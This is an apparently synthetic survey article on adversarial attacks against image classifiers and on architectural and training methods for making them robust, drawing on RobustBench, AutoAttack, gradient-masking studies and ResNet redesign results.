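# Architectural approaches to adversarial robustness in image classifiers

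## How image classifiers are attacked and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical operations. Training on labelled pictures sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. The arrangement of the layers is the network's architecture, which a designer chooses before training begins.

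An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still classifies correctly despite such changes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that the same altered image often fools other networks, even those with a different architecture and different training images.

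Most work on robustness has focused on the training procedure. It is harder to judge whether a better architecture can also help, largely because the way attacks work makes robustness easy to mismeasure.

### The attacker's problem

A picture reaches the network as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so 3,072 in all, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f that turns this list, x, into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A loss function L measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it:

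maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation (the list of changes to the pixel values), ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation central to the field, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) still uses essentially the same one.

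The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one for small images, lets the attacker change all 3,072 values, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every value by about 0.009, a little over 2/255, or change a single value by 0.5. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

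The threat model consists of the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same, and they concede that resistance to such perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, rotating a picture slightly can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255 while leaving its content obvious, so a model that withstands every 8/255 perturbation may still misclassify the rotated picture.

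### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results to get a score, and chooses between two classes by whether the score is above or below zero. The attacker adds 8/255 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 8/255 from every input with a negative one. Each change shifts the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts are in the same direction and total about 0.96. Any picture whose score is within 0.96 of zero can end up in the wrong class, although no single input has visibly changed.

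Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this argument. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, so doubling the number of inputs doubles the shift while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. In the example above, it typically shifts the score by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than the attack. A classifier can therefore be steady under camera noise and still fail under an attack of equal size. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25, which is large, although people can still read the altered digits.

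Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a mostly linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. This counts against linearity as the full explanation, but it does not affect the arithmetic from which Goodfellow and colleagues derived their attack, and the attack still works.

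### Attacks that follow the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights from input to score. It does have a gradient, written ∇ₓL: a list with one entry per pixel value that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step along it:

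x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε. For the linear classifier above, this is the best possible attack. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can produce a weak attack. Khan and colleagues treat FGSM as a minimum test because a model that fails it is not meaningfully robust, but passing it is little evidence of robustness.

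Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The step size is α. The projection Π returns the image to the permitted region, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε. An attacker usually starts at a random point in this region and may repeat the run from several others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does.

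This was too optimistic in practice. PGD as people commonly ran it missed many adversarial examples, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but the probability of the top class rounds to 1 and the computed gradient becomes zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

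Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It runs them in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with a large step, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search on a different loss, which divides the correct class's lead over a wrong class by a gap among the top scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
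- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradient at all. It proposes random changes, reads the resulting scores and keeps whatever helps, for up to 5,000 tries.

AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, though stronger attacks exist. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites one that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models.

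### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the full details of any defence, and can compute gradients. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but cannot predict the actual draws. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target's gradients and instead computes adversarial examples on a substitute model, in the hope that they also fool the target. In a query-based attack, such as Square Attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target and uses its outputs, which may be full scores or only the winning label, to guide the attack.

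Measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current model, a method called adversarial training. It kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. A paper that reports only transfer results therefore makes a much weaker claim, and its figures are not comparable with white-box figures.

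Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a believable threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model. They also reject limits on computing time, since a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Above all, they ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence after all its details are final.

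### Gradient masking

All of this matters most under gradient masking, when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. The model then looks robust under PGD without being robust. Three of the models that Croce and Hein retested show what trustworthy and misleading results look like. They are the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, and an architectural defence that uses "k-winners-take-all" units, in which each layer passes on only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

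| Accuracy in % (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 or 0.031) | Adversarially trained network | Defence by Pang and colleagues | k-winners-take-all network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.14 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 44.75 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| PGD variant, rescaling-proof loss | 44.28 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack (no gradient) | 53.10 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
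| All four together | 44.04 | 0.00 | 18.50 |
| Claim in the original paper | 47.04 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

For the first network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point, and the attack without gradients is weaker, as expected. The second network keeps 89.48% accuracy under one gradient attack and 0% under another. On the third, random search beats every gradient method, and FAB does not cause any correctly classified image to be misclassified. The k-winners-take-all case is more instructive for architecture designers because the change was made to the network's own units, and the standard tools still gave misleading results.

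Athalye and colleagues identify three causes of gradient masking. An operation such as rounding may have no useful derivative. The network may be random, so that one gradient describes only one draw. Or a very long chain of computation may make the gradient vanish or explode. They examined nine defences presented at a 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks, found masking in seven, and broke six of those completely and the other partially.

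Against randomness they use expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step the attacker runs the model several times on the same picture, with fresh random draws, and follows the average of the gradients:

∇ₓL ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ(x), y), where fᵢ is the model under the i-th draw

One of the broken defences switched off neurons at random in every layer. The original evaluation used an attack with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 by averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that averaging improves the estimate of the gradient at x but gives no information about the gradient at nearby points. On a jagged loss surface, an attack can therefore fail even with a very accurate local gradient.

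When an operation g has no useful derivative, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs g itself on the forward pass and replaces it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. If g only cleans up the image, so that g(x) is close to x, the replacement can be the identity function, and the attacker uses the gradient of the rest of the network at g(x). This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps.

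Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, which blocks attacks that rely on gradients. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the encoding alone and 80% in combination with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a sloped approximation of the encoding on the backward pass and reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. In their tests, adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

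Attacks on many defences need both BPDA and EOT. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that masks pixels at random and then reconstructs the image. The original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the random masks. Adding EOT, which does this averaging, showed that the defence was less robust than the same network with adversarial training alone.

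Athalye and colleagues list four signs that a defense may be masking gradients: a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, an attack without gradients does better than a white-box attack, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or a larger perturbation budget does not produce more successes. These signs miss some cases of masking. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace the whole image, so an attack that cannot reduce accuracy to 0% is faulty. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported one of these signs, since transferred examples cut accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

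### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack counts as a failure in both measures. When several attacks are used, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. For example, if two attacks each make the model fail on a different 30% of the test images, robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but 40% when both are used.

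True robustness is the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Attacks instead search for adversarial examples. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack could mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed it. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. A defender has to rule out every attack, including those not yet invented, because a single successful one is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

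Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy. It is the share of test images for which a mathematical proof shows that no change within the budget alters the network's correct answer. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two. Croce and Hein give the example of an MNIST network with 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3 and a certified accuracy of 93.32%, a gap of 0.64 percentage points. The gap is usually much wider, particularly for networks not designed to be certified.

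Most results come from three photograph datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has larger images in a thousand classes. Attacks on ImageNet customarily use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models under fixed budgets and also records any stronger result from other attacks. Its maintainers exclude models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop for each image, because no standard attack is reliable on them. This rule is awkward for architecture research because it excludes any network with built-in noise and leaves adaptive testing of such designs to their developers or anyone else who chooses to attack them.

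An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 186 models from the leaderboard, and the most robust one for CIFAR-10 at that budget reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Bunzel's main concern is the loss of clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a figure that papers on robust models rarely mention. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found the clean accuracy of the same architecture without adversarial training, and the robust versions' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower.

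### Where a defence can act

A designer can try to make a classifier more robust in four ways. The first is to change the architecture: the kinds of layers, their number and width, how they connect, and how strongly they can amplify a small change. The second is to change the training, above all through adversarial training, which Bunzel describes as the most widely studied family of defences. The third is to compress, denoise or regenerate the picture before it reaches the network. The fourth is to add a separate detector that flags suspicious pictures. The system may then decline to answer, so plain accuracy no longer describes its performance.

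These categories overlap. Thermometer encoding, for example, can be seen as a filter that processes the input or as the first layer of the architecture, and a white-box attacker can differentiate through it or around it in both cases. Defenses are also often combined, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. When a new architecture is combined with adversarial training, the useful comparison is with the robust accuracy of an ordinary network of similar size after the same training, under the same attack.

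## Residual networks redesigned for adversarial training

Ordinary training leaves ImageNet networks as defenceless against white-box attacks as CIFAR-10 networks. The ordinarily trained ImageNet model in Croce and colleagues' RobustBench list also has 0.00% robust accuracy. Designers seeking a more robust architecture therefore usually start from adversarial training and look for a network that gains more from it.

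### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training places the attacker's problem inside the designer's. Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures low. Adversarial training searches for weights that keep the average low even after an attacker has altered every picture:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

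Solving the inner maximisation exactly is infeasible, so the training program runs an attack instead. One round of the loop goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and move each one to a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Run K steps of PGD on each picture against the network with its present weights, so that the loss rises.
3. Pass the altered pictures through the network and compute the loss against the original, correct labels.
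4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Throw the altered pictures away and start again with the next batch.

The altered pictures have to be regenerated during training because every update changes which perturbations work. A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to handle those and stay vulnerable to new ones. Step 4 treats the altered picture as fixed data, even though the attack that produced it depended on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which applies when the attack has found the true maximum of the loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the quality of the training depends on the quality of the attack.

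Several later methods keep the adversarial training loop and change the loss. TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019) adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture to a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the unaltered and altered pictures. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. MART gives extra weight to pictures that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

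### What it costs

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass, so training with K steps needs K + 1 pairs of passes per image in each epoch (run through the whole training set), while ordinary training needs one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes robust ImageNet networks trained with three attack steps for 300 epochs, or 1,200 pairs of passes per image.

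In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced fast adversarial training, which needs much less compute. It uses a single FGSM step and, on ImageNet, 15 epochs, or 30 passes per image. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *RobArch* that it can train a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, in under 13 hours. The resulting network is less robust. RobustBench lists 26.24% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 after fast training and 34.96% after standard adversarial training.

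One-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes resistant to FGSM but loses its robustness to PGD, often suddenly. When Peng and colleagues shrank the filters in a ResNet-50's first layer from 7 by 7 pixels to 5 by 5 or 3 by 3, fast training produced a completely non-robust model. Such failures matter here because much of the evidence about architecture comes from networks trained with fast training.

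Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. On RobustBench, a ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary training and 64.02% after standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the size of the loss depends heavily on the training data. The usual test network there is a wide residual network (WRN). WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times as many channels (parallel feature maps) as the basic design. Ordinary training gives it 94.78% clean accuracy. In *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), standard adversarial training gave it 85.44%. A 2023 recipe by Wang and colleagues adds images from a diffusion model, which generates them from noise, and brings clean accuracy back up to 92.44%.

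Training for robustness to small perturbations can reduce robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the full set of corruptions.

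### The best results and where they came from

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench list is a WRN-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-100 model has 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the top entry is Swin-L, a transformer with 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.62% clean accuracy. The newest entries in the list date from 2024, so better models may exist.

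Bunzel's top CIFAR-10 model has even higher robust accuracy, at 75.28%. RobustBench lists a model with the same 93.6% clean accuracy but only 73.10% robust accuracy, a WRN-94-16 with an extra step that sparsifies its features after training. The two robust accuracies may well describe the same model before and after a stronger attack, because RobustBench records the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated.

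Peng and colleagues trained ordinary WRNs of several sizes with several recipes, which makes it possible to separate the effect of size from that of the training recipe. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raises the number of weights from 37 million to 267 million. With standard adversarial training on the original CIFAR-10 images, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.45% to 50.19%. With a million generated images and a 400-epoch schedule, accuracy rose from 61.66% to 65.02%. The change of recipe therefore added 13 to 15 points, compared with 2 to 3 for the sevenfold increase in size. Increasing the size also helped more when there was more data. With fifty million generated images, the larger network reached 70.69%.

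The 2024 scaling-law paper also added a smaller network to the list, a WRN-82-8 with 71.59% robust accuracy. The WRN-94-16 has between four and five times as many weights and is 2.12 points more robust. If the two had comparable training, robustness rose by about one point per doubling in size, close to the rate in the Wang-style networks above. At that rate, closing the 20-point gap between robust and clean accuracy through size alone would take about 20 doublings, or a network a million times larger. This extrapolation is too crude to take literally, but it explains the interest in getting more robustness out of each weight.

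### Robust Principles

Peng and colleagues set out to redesign residual networks for adversarial training. A residual network consists of blocks that each compute a correction F(x) and add it to their input x, so the output is x + F(x). The blocks form stages, and each new stage halves the height and width of the feature maps and usually has more channels. A stem before the stages shrinks the input image, and a final layer after them produces the class scores.

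Earlier research on robust architectures had mostly used CIFAR-10 and reached conflicting conclusions. Peng and colleagues ran their experiments on ImageNet instead. They changed one component of a ResNet-50 at a time, keeping the network near 26 million weights. They trained every version with the same fast adversarial training and measured its accuracy under ten steps of PGD. They then combined the components that had helped and checked the result with better training and AutoAttack.

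**Depth and width.** The depth D of a stage is its number of blocks, and its width W is the number of channels in its 3-by-3 convolutions. Peng and colleagues describe the shape of a network with n stages by its average width-to-depth ratio, leaving out the last stage:

WD ratio = (1/(n−1)) · Σ Wᵢ/Dᵢ, for i from 1 to n−1

A network's width-to-depth ratio is the number of channels in a stage divided by the number of blocks, averaged over every stage except the last. The last stage is left out because earlier work had found that shrinking it improves robustness. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, with 64, 128 and 256 channels, so the ratios are 21.3, 32 and 42.7, and their average is 32.

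Peng and colleagues sampled networks at random, with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. They compared the networks by their ratio of width to depth, which is the number of channels divided by the number of blocks, averaged over every stage but the last. Accuracy, both clean and under attack, tended to fall as this ratio rose. They took the most accurate tenth of the networks at each of several attack budgets, and the groups' ratios overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5. Their redesigned ResNet-50 has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks with 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels, which gives a ratio of 8.99. It is much deeper and narrower than the original, though its last stage has only one block.

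Networks with a ratio near zero trained unstably and ended up less robust. Instability is a known weakness of one-step training, so the lower end of the range may partly reflect the training method. This concern doesn't apply to the upper end or to the advantage over a ratio of 32.

The stem of a ResNet-50 halves the image's height and width twice, first with a convolution and then with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Peng and colleagues removed the pooling and moved the second halving into the first block of the first stage. Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.59% to 33.08%.

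They compared this with the "patchify" stem of transformers, which cuts the picture into squares that do not overlap. With 4-by-4 squares, accuracy was 31.68%. To find out why the convolutional stem did better, they kept the 4-by-4 filter but moved it in smaller steps, so that neighbouring squares overlapped more. Accuracy rose to 32.41% with steps of three pixels, 32.83% with two and 33.20% with one, about level with the convolutional stem. A smaller step also shrinks the picture less, so this test does not fully separate the benefit of overlap from that of finer sampling. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels improved accuracy further and added only about 10,000 weights.

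Peng and colleagues made two changes to the residual block. One was to add a squeeze-and-excitation unit, which averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting factor. The network's hidden layer has 1/r as many values as there are channels. With r = 4, the unit raised accuracy on ImageNet from 30.59% to 32.64%.

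This conflicted with a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues, which found that the plain unit hurts robustness on CIFAR-10. Those tests used r = 16, so Peng and colleagues suspected that the ratio explained the difference and tried six values of r on CIFAR-10. A WRN-22-10 without the unit had 48.38% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the unit raised this to 49.13% with r = 4 but lowered it to 47.44% with r = 64. At r = 16, the value Huang and colleagues had used, the unit still helped slightly (48.89%), so the ratio cannot be the whole explanation for the disagreement.

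The other change was to the activation function, which a network applies to each value between its linear layers. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Replacing it with SiLU, a smooth alternative defined as x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), raised accuracy from 30.59% to 34.07%, the largest gain from any single change to the stem or the blocks. Versions of SiLU with an extra trainable parameter did no better. Removing some of the three activations in each block, which helps clean accuracy in some modern designs, made the network less robust.

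The combined effect was as follows. Each figure is an average over three training runs with three evaluations each.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, fast adversarial training (each row keeps the changes above it) | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under PGD at 4/255, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| Deeper, narrower stages | 57.85 | 33.87 |
| Later downsampling and wider stem | 58.00 | 34.90 |
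| Squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22 | 36.43 |
| SiLU in place of ReLU | 62.02 | 39.65 |

The standard deviations under attack are at most 0.31 points, so the gain at every step is well outside the noise. The gains overlap, since the two stem changes added 2.49 and 1.47 points separately but only 1.03 together once the stages were deeper. Clean accuracy also rose at every step, so the redesign makes the network better at adversarial training in general rather than trading clean accuracy for robustness.

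### How well the gains hold up

Peng and colleagues then applied the principles to larger networks and other training recipes, and measured the results with AutoAttack. These are some of the pairs from their tests:

| Network and training | Original, % | Redesigned, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 34.96 | 44.14 | 9.18 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101, standard | 39.78 | 46.26 | 6.48 |
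| ImageNet, WRN-101-2, standard | 42.00 | 48.94 | 6.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, standard | 48.45 | 51.96 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, TRADES | 51.79 | 52.10 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 1 million generated pictures | 61.66 | 65.11 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, 1 million generated pictures | 65.02 | 66.33 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, 50 million generated pictures | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.38 |

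The ImageNet gains are large, and gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for them. If the redesign had merely made gradients less useful, AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, should have found many more adversarial examples than PGD. The redesigned ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 47.77% under 100-step PGD to 44.14% under AutoAttack, a drop of 3.63 points, compared with 4.00 for the original. The redesigned WRN-101-2 has 104 million weights, fewer than the original's 127 million, so size does not explain its advantage.

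The gains on CIFAR are less uniform. Peng and colleagues summarise them as 1 to 3 points, but individual gains range from 0.21 to 3.51. For the WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, the gain shrank from 1.94 points with standard training to 1.31 with a million generated images and 0.38 with fifty million, although that was still enough for first place on RobustBench at the time. This may plausibly be because a better shape and more data partly make up for the same shortcomings. However, one network is weak evidence for this, and on two smaller WRNs a million generated images left the CIFAR-10 gain about the same or slightly larger.

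### RobArch and the fixed parameter budget

The earlier *RobArch* study, by the same team, has a broader set of single-component tests. Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 models on ImageNet. They criticized previous researchers for changing an architecture and its size together. Larger networks are generally more robust after adversarial training, so a gain could have come from size alone. The team therefore held the number of weights near 26 million and adjusted the width whenever another change added weights.

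Enlarging the 3-by-3 filters in all stages of a ResNet-50 to 7 by 7 raised accuracy under PGD from 30.43% to 34.67%, but it also tripled the number of weights, from 26 to 76 million. When Peng and colleagues later compared three ways to enlarge a network to 46 million weights, larger filters came last with 41.00%, behind more channels (41.43%) and more blocks (42.06%). At 104 million weights, the best option was to add channels to the network they had already deepened, because even deeper networks did worse.

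The study also found several changes that lowered accuracy. Spreading the filter's sampling points further apart, which enlarges the area it covers without adding weights, lowered accuracy to 28.38%. Inverted bottlenecks, which widen the channels in the middle of a block, also lowered it. Replacing batch normalisation, which standardises each channel over a batch of images, with a version that works on one image at a time lowered accuracy to 8.54%. Helpful changes did not always combine well. Three changes to the width settings each raised accuracy alone, the best to 32.09%, but together they gave 31.04%.

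*RobArch* and *Robust Principles* report the same clean accuracies and the same AutoAttack accuracies (44.14%, 46.26% and 48.94%) for their three ImageNet networks, so they do not count as two independent confirmations of the design rules. RobustBench's own evaluation of the largest network matches the 48.94% figure, which confirms that measurement. A second team would still have to train such networks from scratch to confirm the rules.

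### Why the activation function matters

The usual explanation for SiLU's large gain on ImageNet is that it is smooth. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while a smooth activation function provides better gradients for both the attack and training. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that smoothness is not enough and that there is an optimal sharpness for the function's bend.

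They measure sharpness by the largest second derivative, max |σ″|, and vary it with a family of functions that includes

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx)), with max |σ″| = α/2

At α = 1, this function is SiLU, also known as Swish, with a maximum second derivative of 0.5. As α grows, the curve approaches ReLU, whose second derivative is effectively infinite at the kink. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches a straight line. Yu and colleagues also used two related functions, one gentler and one more complex, with maximum second derivatives of α/4 and α respectively. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each integer value of α from 1 to 50.

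The three functions' robust accuracy curves were quite different when plotted against α, but nearly coincided when plotted against the maximum second derivative, up to a value of about 15. All three peaked at a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10. The same range was also best on CIFAR-100, on a WRN-28-10 and with two other training methods. With a maximum second derivative of 7, the function above reached 54.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 51.69% for GELU, which is also smooth. Its clean accuracy was 87.24%, compared with 85.23% for ReLU.

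Their explanation concerns the loss as a function of the weights. Many researchers associate a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, with better performance on new data. For a network with one hidden layer, output f, target y and squared loss, the curvature of the loss along a hidden weight from input xⱼ to unit i is

(vᵢ · σ′(zᵢ) · xⱼ)² + (f − y) · vᵢ · σ″(zᵢ) · xⱼ²

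Here zᵢ is the value that enters the unit's activation function and vᵢ is the weight from the unit to the output. The activation function's second derivative is multiplied by the error f − y, which stays large for much of adversarial training. Yu and colleagues measured the typical size of these curvatures and found that it was lowest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, where robustness was highest. However, they measured networks with ordinary training, so the link to adversarial training is indirect.

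Several other results fit the theory less well. For example, among the standard functions they compared, ELU has a larger maximum second derivative than GELU (1.0 against 0.8), so it should be slightly more robust. But its robust accuracy was 43.11%, more than eight points below GELU's. Sharpness evidently does not determine robustness across functions of different shapes. Yu and colleagues also ran each setting only once, although the peak is unlikely to be due to chance because the trend is smooth across many neighbouring settings.

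Changing α does not change the set of functions that a ResNet can represent. The activation x/(1 + e^(−αx)) equals SiLU(αx)/α, so α only multiplies the input and divides the output. Batch normalisation already multiplies each channel by a trainable scale before the activation, and the next layer's weights multiply the result, so a network with plain SiLU could compute the same function as one with α = 14 by learning larger scales. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low values of α to limited expressive power, but the formula suggests that they come from where training starts and how easily it reaches a good solution.

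This may help explain why results for SiLU conflict. SiLU beat ReLU by 3.48 points on ImageNet in *Robust Principles*, but was 3.29 points worse on CIFAR-10 in tests by Yu and colleagues. The datasets, networks and training methods all differ. One possible explanation is weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls weights towards zero. According to Peng and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that smooth activations outperformed ReLU only when weight decay did not apply to the trainable scales of batch normalisation. A network could use those same scales to sharpen SiLU by itself. Nobody has yet tested whether weight decay accounts for the conflicting results.

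### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches through a mechanism called attention. The original version, ViT, compares all patches with each other, while Swin limits the comparison to local windows. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from Swin, including the patchify stem.

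Direct comparisons of the two families depend heavily on how the networks are trained. After fast adversarial training in the tests of Peng and colleagues, a ResNet-50 had 30.43% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, and a Swin of similar size had 18.49%. ConvNeXt, which has no attention, did even worse, with 10.51%, so attention alone doesn't explain the low scores. Peng and colleagues attribute both failures to the training recipe, since these networks normally train with a different optimiser, much smaller learning rates and heavier data augmentation (random changes such as crops and colour shifts). With a suitable recipe, a ConvNeXt of the same size with a convolutional stem has 49.46% accuracy under AutoAttack in the RobustBench list, slightly more than the redesigned WRN-101-2, which has over three times as many weights.

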